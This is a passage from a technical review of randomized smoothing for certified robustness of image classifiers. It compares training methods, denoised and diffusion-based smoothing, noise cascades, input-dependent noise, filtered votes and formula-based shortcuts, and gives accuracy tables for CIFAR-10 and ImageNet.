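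A classifier can have a high average radius without learning anything. On a test set with two equally common classes, a program that always answers with the first class is wrong on half of the images. On the other half, all 100,000 noisy copies of each image get the right label, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With errors counted as zero, the program's average radius is 1.9σ. A classifier that gives the right label 90% of the vote on every image makes no errors, but its average radius is only about 1.28σ.

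Which program ranks higher can also depend on the number of copies. Sun and colleagues calculate that at σ = 1 the constant program has the larger average radius with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the smaller with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the larger again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). With enough copies, its average radius can be arbitrarily large.

### Training that treats easy and hard images differently

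Among the earlier methods that Sun and colleagues compared, CAT-RS had the highest average radius on CIFAR-10. Jeong, Kim and Shin presented it in 2023 in *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*. To estimate how robust the network can be at an image, they use the share of the image's noisy copies that the network labels correctly, which takes little compute to measure. They argue that for some images this share should stay well below 1, because the network could label the hardest noisy copies correctly only by memorising the noise.

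For each training image, CAT-RS draws four noisy copies and counts how many the network classifies correctly. It then draws a random number K, the number of successes in four trials at that success rate, and trains only on the K copies with the smallest losses, or on one copy if K is 0. If K is 4, it also searches near the noisy copies for the noise that most disturbs the network's prediction, and trains on that too. This extra step always happens when the network gets all four copies right, but only 32% of the time when it gets three right and 6% when it gets two right.

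Sun and colleagues went further and dropped hard images altogether. They trained a network on noisy images in the usual way for the first 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the data, then discarded every training image whose right label had a vote share below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. This left 91% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0. They also sampled images with a larger estimated radius more often, and searched for noise of the same length as the original noise that would make the network mislabel the image.

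The table gives the average radius on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in brackets.

| σ | Noise augmentation | Discarding alone | CAT-RS | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.486 (81.3%) | 0.515 (81.2%) | 0.562 (76.3%) | 0.564 (76.6%) |
| 0.5 | 0.562 (68.7%) | 0.627 (68.4%) | 0.757 (62.3%) | 0.760 (59.3%) |
| 1.0 | 0.534 (51.5%) | 0.665 (46.8%) | 0.815 (43.2%) | 0.844 (42.0%) |

Together, the changes gave the highest average radius at every noise level, but accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower than with noise augmentation. The lead in average radius is clear only at σ = 1.0. Over three runs, the average radius was 0.561 at σ = 0.25 and 0.759 at σ = 0.5, too close to CAT-RS to show a real difference. On ImageNet, a version of the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier improvement over noise augmentation.

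Discarding hard images accounts for only part of the increase, and it hardly changed accuracy at the two lower noise levels. Searching for difficult noise lowered accuracy more, to 76.7% at σ = 0.25 and 63.4% at σ = 0.5 when used alone.

### What happens to the images near the boundary

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares instead of the average radius. Part of this distribution follows from their certified accuracies, because each radius corresponds to a vote share. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the percentages of test images are:

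| Training | Right label has over 50% of the vote | Between 50% and 69% | Over 99.98% | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 68.7 | 11.1 | 4.8 | 0.562 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 5.5 | 20.6 | 0.757 |
| Sun and colleagues | 59.3 | 4.5 | 23.0 | 0.760 |

The specialised methods produce many more near-unanimous votes than noise augmentation, and fewer than half as many narrow wins. They also have more images on which the right label gets almost no votes. For any threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65, noise augmentation has the most images on which the right label's vote share exceeds that threshold, at all three noise levels. The right label wins a majority on 940 more images in every 10,000 under noise augmentation than under the record-setting method.

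Sun and colleagues also compared the influence of easy and hard images on training, measured by the size of the change each image would make to the network's weights. They counted an image as easy if its vote share was above one half. Easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones with noise augmentation and 4.28 times the influence with CAT-RS.

Jeong and colleagues describe their method, CAT-RS, almost the opposite way, as protecting accuracy on low-confidence images by not requiring too much robustness there. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS had higher certified accuracy at every radius than SmoothMix, an earlier specialised method. But it was right on only 62.3% of images, compared with 65.7% for the noise-augmented network in the same comparison, a gap of 3.4 points. Sun and colleagues trained their noise-augmented network on four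 noisy copies of each image, as CAT-RS does, and it reached 68.7%, which widens the gap to 6.4 points.

CAT-RS did better on CIFAR-10-C, a test set of damaged pictures. At σ = 0.25, its vote was right on 70.1% of them, compared with 64.4% for noise augmentation, and it was more accurate on every kind of damage except fog and low contrast, 13 of the 15. Giving less weight to hard training images therefore doesn't always lower accuracy on difficult test images, though this comparison again used the weaker baseline.

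## Can the averaging be changed to keep the corrections and lose less accuracy?

Training that favours easy images gives larger radii, but the model then mislabels more images near the boundary. Other researchers change the averaging instead. They clean up the noisy copies before the vote, vary the amount of noise, discard some votes, or replace the sampling with a formula. When such a change recovers accuracy, it also helps explain why the plain vote was less accurate.

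### Cleaning the copies before the vote

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, keep a classifier C that has trained only on clean photographs and put a second network, the denoiser D, in front of it. For each noisy copy, D estimates the original image and C labels the estimate:

f(x + ε) = C(D(x + ε))

The certificate needs no changes, because the theorem holds for any f and the two networks together count as one f.

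They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. The simplest training goal is to minimize the squared distance between the estimate and the original, but a denoiser can do this well and still lose details that C relies on. So they also trained denoisers to make C give the estimate the same label as the clean image, while leaving C unchanged. For a classifier whose weights are secret, such as a commercial service, they trained the denoiser with other networks in place of the classifier.

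On CIFAR-10, adding a denoiser raised the vote's accuracy with an ordinary 110-layer network from 10% to 72%, and the vote was correct with a certified radius of at least 0.25 on 56% of images. The comparable noise-trained network scored 77% and 59%. On ImageNet, a denoiser raised the vote's accuracy from 12% to 60% and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The classifiers were never trained on noise, so most of the accuracy lost without a denoiser came from giving them unfamiliar inputs.

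Salman and colleagues point out that the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise, not the attacker's change. It could hardly preserve that change anyway, because the noise makes the clean and attacked images hard to tell apart. If the two images are 0.159 apart and noise with σ = 0.25 is added to one of them, someone who knew both images exactly could tell which one the noisy copy came from only about 62% of the time. The denoiser must therefore give similar estimates for both, so if C labels most of the estimates for the clean image correctly, it will usually label most of those for the attacked image correctly too.

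### Borrowing a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoisers with published diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to estimate a clean image from a mixture

√a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

at many values of a. To use one for smoothing, a program picks the a for which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √a and runs the model once.

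A single run gives a blurry estimate, roughly the average of all the images that could have produced the noisy copy. Diffusion models normally run hundreds of steps and add a little fresh noise at each, which gives sharper pictures. But at σ = 1.0 the sharp details were often invented, and some of the pictures showed a different kind of object. The single run was therefore more accurate as well as much cheaper. (A newer multi-step procedure that adds no fresh noise did better still, but it needs 35 runs of the model per copy.)

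Training the denoiser, a diffusion model, on many noise levels also helped. In one comparison at σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier recognised 60.1% of the denoised images when the denoiser was trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when the denoiser was trained on the full range.

On ImageNet, the classifier was right on 88.6% of clean images. The vote was right on 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. The noise-trained networks of 2019 were right on 67%, 57% and 44% at the same noise levels. Part of the improvement comes from using a much stronger classifier that had trained on extra data.

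Carlini and colleagues also report how often two CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly classify a single noisy copy after denoising. These figures allow a direct comparison between accuracy on one copy and accuracy of the vote. The earlier certified accuracies could only bound the difference.

| Classifier (accuracy on clean images) | σ | One denoised copy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (97.9%) | 0.25 | 84.9% | 88.1% |
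| ViT | 0.5 | 71.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT | 1.0 | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Wide-ResNet (95.2%) | 0.25 | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.5 | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | 1.0 | 35.8% | 33.2% |

Voting raises accuracy by 2 to 5 points at the two lower noise levels and lowers it slightly at the highest, where many images have no majority label and count as failures. With the ViT at σ = 0.25, noise and denoising together lower accuracy by 13 points and voting recovers about 3 of those points, so the jury effect here is real but small compared with the damage that the noise does to each copy.

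Jeong and Shin tested denoising with the same ViT-B/16 design that they trained on noisy images. Compared with noise training, denoising raised the vote's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.5% at σ = 0.25, from 69.9% to 75.3% at 0.5 and from 42.2% to 48.6% at 1.0. These gains are between a tenth and a quarter of the accuracy that noise training loses. A denoiser cannot determine what a feature was once the noise has hidden it.

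Denoising the noisy copies before classifying them protects clean accuracy by making the vote change fewer labels. The average still covers widely scattered noisy copies, but the classifier labels only their restored versions, which lie much closer to real photographs. A perfect denoiser would turn every noisy copy of a photograph back into the original. The smoothed classifier would then agree with the ordinary one on every clean image, so it would lose no accuracy but also correct no ordinary errors.

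Denoised images still differ slightly from natural ones. When Carlini and colleagues trained the Wide-ResNet further on denoised images, the accuracy of its vote at σ = 0.5 rose from 65.8% to 74.5%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same mismatch. For MNIST at σ = 0.25, it reports 94.2% accuracy with a pretrained diffusion denoiser and 99.4% with noise training and the Consistency penalty, so a denoiser is not always the better choice.

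Some systems restore each noisy copy several times, with different random details, and choose that copy's label by a vote among the restorations. On ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that using five such votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The paper attributes the rise to easy images, where the extra votes increase the share of the right label. The jury theorem also explains the fall, because on hard images the extra votes strengthen a wrong label that was already ahead.

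The main drawback is the time needed to run a large diffusion model on every copy. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the CIFAR-10 system handles 825 copies a second. A prediction from 100 copies takes about an eighth of a second, and a certificate from 100,000 takes two minutes.

### Starting with strong noise and backing off

Strong noise can certify larger radii than weak noise but loses more accuracy. Jeong and Shin combine both in a cascade that starts with the vote at σ = 1.0 and returns any label with more than half of the vote. If there is none, it tries σ = 0.5, then 0.25, and abstains if no level produces a majority. One diffusion model can denoise the inputs at all three levels.

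An attacker can change the cascade's answer in two ways: by overturning the vote at the level where it stopped, or by giving another label a majority at a stronger level, which the program consults earlier. The certified radius has to rule out both. If the cascade stops at level σₖ, where its label has vote share p, the radius is the smallest of

σₖΦ⁻¹(p) and σⱼΦ⁻¹(1 − qⱼ)

where j runs over the stronger levels and qⱼ is the largest share of any other label there. Suppose the right label has 99% of the vote at σ = 0.25, but a wrong one had 45% at σ = 1.0. The low-noise vote alone would certify a radius of 0.58. The cascade certifies only 0.13.

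On ImageNet, compared with using σ = 1.0 alone, the cascade raised accuracy from 30.6% to 69.0% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.6%. It was less accurate than σ = 0.25 alone, which scored 78.8% but can't certify any radius above 0.95.

Jeong and Shin divide the errors on CIFAR-10 into what they call over-smoothing, where no label has a majority, and over-confidence, where a wrong label has a majority.

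| System | No majority | Wrong majority | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.0 alone | 43.8% | 7.6% | 48.6% |
| Cascade | 5.0% | 14.5% | 80.5% |
| Cascade, denoiser trained against repeated errors | 4.7% | 11.4% | 83.9% |

Weaker noise settled undecided images amounting to 38.8 points, about 32 points correctly and 7 points wrongly. Most of the images that strong noise loses are therefore not especially hard. The neighbourhood was too wide for them, and averaging over a narrower one gives the right answer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that averaging over a wider neighbourhood makes a better ensemble.

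The cascade stops when it finds a majority at σ = 1.0, so it can't correct that majority if it is wrong. Jeong and Shin therefore retrained the denoiser, which changes f rather than the averaging. Whenever two noisy copies of a training image led to the same wrong label, the training pushed one of them towards a different answer. This breaks up some wrong majorities, so the cascade moves on to weaker noise.

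The shared denoiser also matters. A cascade of separate networks, each trained at its own noise level, classified only 70.7% of images correctly, although the σ = 0.25 network alone scored 87.0%.

### Choosing the noise for each image

A more direct approach is to let σ depend on the input. According to Súkeník and colleagues, a small σ near a decision boundary keeps the boundary of g close to that of f, while a large σ far from any boundary certifies a larger radius. In their example of a disc with a thin slice, using less noise near the boundary corrected the labels of some points that constant noise had mislabelled.

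The reasoning for reducing noise near boundaries conflicts with the explanation of smoothing as error correction. If the vote helps by correcting inputs just past a misplaced boundary, the noise should be strongest there. Reducing it there assumes that, for ordinary images near a boundary, noise makes more correct labels wrong than wrong labels correct.

The ordinary certificate also fails when σ varies. Its proof compares two noise distributions of the same width, for which the worst possible boundary is a flat plane. When the widths differ, the worst boundary is a sphere, and in high dimensions a sphere can separate the two distributions almost completely even if the difference is small. At σ = 0.5, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie 27.7 from the original, give or take about 1. At σ = 0.45, the distance is 24.9, again give or take about 1. A classifier could give one label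 to everything closer than 26.3 and another to everything farther away. The smoothed label would then change when σ dropped by a tenth, even if the image stayed the same.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same objection to several published methods that choose the noise based on the input: the proof requires the same noise distribution for the original image and the attacked one.

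Súkeník and colleagues prove how little σ may vary if the only thing known about f is its vote share. Suppose an image has noise level σ₀ and winning share p_A, and a nearby image has a lower level σ₁. No certificate of this kind can connect the two, however close they are, if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d))

where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 and a share of 90%, σ₁ can be at most about 3% lower than σ₀. For a share of 99.9%, the limit is about 5%. On ImageNet, with far more dimensions, the limits are about 0.3% and 0.6%. These are best cases for two images at almost the same point, and the limits tighten with distance.

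They then built a version that respects the limit. It gives more noise to images that lie far from their 20 nearest training images, and in the main tests the logarithm of σ changes by at most 0.01 per unit of distance. Two CIFAR-10 images are typically about 16 apart, so their noise levels can differ by at most 17%. With so little freedom, the method had almost no effect on clean accuracy:

| Average over 8 runs, CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
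|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 85.1% | 79.2% | 67.4% |
| Noise varying slowly with the input | 85.2% | 78.0% | 67.3% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the gaps between classes didn't narrow either.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the limit by changing σ in jumps. A first smoothed classifier takes the image and selects one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Because this classifier is smoothed, it has a radius within which its selection provably stays the same. A second smoothed classifier, with its own radius, then labels the image at the selected level. Within the smaller of the two radii, σ is constant, so the ordinary theorem applies. The two steps share the allowed probability of error. Sun, Mao and Vechev checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

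The first classifier was trained to predict which noise level gives each training image the largest certified radius. The method therefore chooses noise to enlarge radii, and it raises accuracy only if the noise levels that give larger radii also give more accurate predictions.

The fine-tuned dual system certified more CIFAR-10 images than the cascade at most radii (45.3% against 39.2% at radius 0.5), but was right on fewer images at radius 0 (70.5% against 76.5%). Carlini and colleagues' system, using constant noise at σ = 0.5 and no fine-tuning, beat the fine-tuned dual system at both of these radii in the same tests, with 73.5% at radius 0 and 49.5% at radius 0.5. It also did better on ImageNet at every reported radius up to 1.5. Choosing the noise per image lets one system cover small and large radii, but so far it doesn't recover the accuracy lost to noise.

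It also takes longer. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies on one graphics card took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for constant noise and an average of 20.2 for the cascade.

The table gives the percentage of images that each system labels correctly with at least the stated radius.

| System | σ | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 |
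|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 77 | 42 | 67 | 49 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 91.2 | 65.5 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 77.0 | 53.4 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 |
| Cascade with retrained denoiser, Jeong and Shin | 0.25 to 1.0 | 79.6 | 40.5 | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 |
| Dual smoothing, Sun and colleagues | up to 1.0 | 70.5 | 45.3 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 |

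The highest figure in every column dates from 2022 and comes from using constant noise and a good denoiser, although the classifiers differ and the 91.2% and 65.5% results include fine-tuning on denoised images.

### Counting only the confident copies

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure before taking the vote, because predictions on those copies might seem unreliable. The usual radius formula can then fail, as described earlier, and Khilji and colleagues work out which certificates remain valid.

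If the surviving copies come from a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the usual formula still holds. For any other fixed rule, one can count the discarded copies as votes for nobody. Let s_A be the share of all copies that survive and get the winning label, and s_B the same for the runner-up. The radius is then

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B))

Filtering could increase this radius if it removed wrong votes at a much higher rate than correct ones. Suppose that 80% of the copies get the correct label and 20% get a wrong one. After filtering, the correctly labeled copies that remain make up 45% of the original total, and the wrongly labeled ones make up 2%. At σ = 0.25, the radius rises from 0.21 to 0.24.

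In experiments by Khilji and colleagues, filtering reduced the share of test images that the valid certificate covered. They took a published CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25 and kept only the noisy copies on which its top probability exceeded 0.9, about half of them. At radius 0.5, the valid certificate covered 32.0% of test images with filtering and 39.2% without. The invalid formula would have given 60.1%. They also attacked 128 images and confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed within the radius given by the invalid formula. When they compared nine confidence thresholds, not filtering worked best.

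One special filter, which keeps copies lying in two bands on either side of a plane, has a proven tighter certificate. At radius 0.2, that certificate covered 892 of 2,000 images, more than the general method's 725 but fewer than the 948 covered by unfiltered smoothing.

A filtered vote averages over only a selected part of the neighbourhood. It needs as many runs of the network as an unfiltered vote, since the program has to classify each copy before it can filter it. The results suggest that the votes of low-confidence copies favour the right label often enough that removing them does more harm than good.

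### Replacing the sample with a formula

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report much higher figures from a method that avoids both noise training and most of the computation. Their network runs once, on the unaltered image. They also compute its derivatives there, and from these predict how its scores would vary under noise if the network were linear. The predicted scores follow a normal distribution, centred on the scores for the clean image, with covariance

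σ² W J Jᵀ Wᵀ

plus terms for uncertainty about the weights. J holds the derivatives of the network's internal features, and W is its last layer. A known approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random sets of class probabilities that add up to 1. The program draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which is cheap, counts how often the leading label comes out on top, and puts a lower bound on that share into the usual radius formula.

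With networks trained without noise and σ = 0.5, the paper reports:

| Data | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary vote | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace-bridged | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary vote | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 123.5 |
| ImageNet | Laplace-bridged | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

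On a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, the time for one small network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

The formula does not estimate the true vote shares, so it is not a faster way to compute randomized smoothing with its guarantee intact, as Lin and colleagues present it. Its accuracy in their own table is 77 points higher than the sampled vote's 8.4%, and the two would be close if the formula estimated those shares. They differ because the noisy copies at σ = 0.5 lie at a distance of 27.7 from the original image, where a network trained on clean images behaves nothing like its linear approximation.

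The paper's error bound doesn't account for this gap, because it compares the Dirichlet distribution with the normal distribution of scores and leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but the certified radius depends on the true vote share, which the method never measures.

Adversarial examples also make it hard to believe a guarantee that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 75% of images keep their label under any change shorter than 1.0. Cao and Gong fooled such a network with changes averaging 0.11 in length. The network's scores for the altered images favour the wrong label, and the Laplace-bridged method starts from those scores, so it will usually return the wrong label too.

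The method therefore extrapolates from a single point and doesn't average over a neighbourhood in the way that correction requires. With two labels, a linear network has a flat boundary, which averaging would not move. The method's accuracy at radius 0 is high because it mostly repeats the ordinary network's predictions, but it is still about 9 points below the 94.3% that Wang and colleagues measured for an undefended network of the same depth.

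The method in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* trains with noise whose strength differs between pixels. The same table lists it at 83.3% at radius 0 and 74.0% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10. With such noise, the certified region is an ellipsoid, and the size of the largest ball inside it depends on the weakest noise. These figures are comparable with the others only if the radius refers to that ball.

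Certification can use less computation without changing the vote, but the guarantee becomes weaker. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) still choose the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, but replace the 1,950 further copies used for the certificate with a test on a single copy. They set the strictness of the test on a sample of unlabelled images so that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% both pass it and have a label that an attacker has changed. Passing the test therefore does not guarantee anything about a particular image. Clean accuracy is unchanged because the labels still come from the vote. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the full procedure certified 70% of images at radius 0.14, while 56% passed the single-copy test with about a fortieth of the computation.
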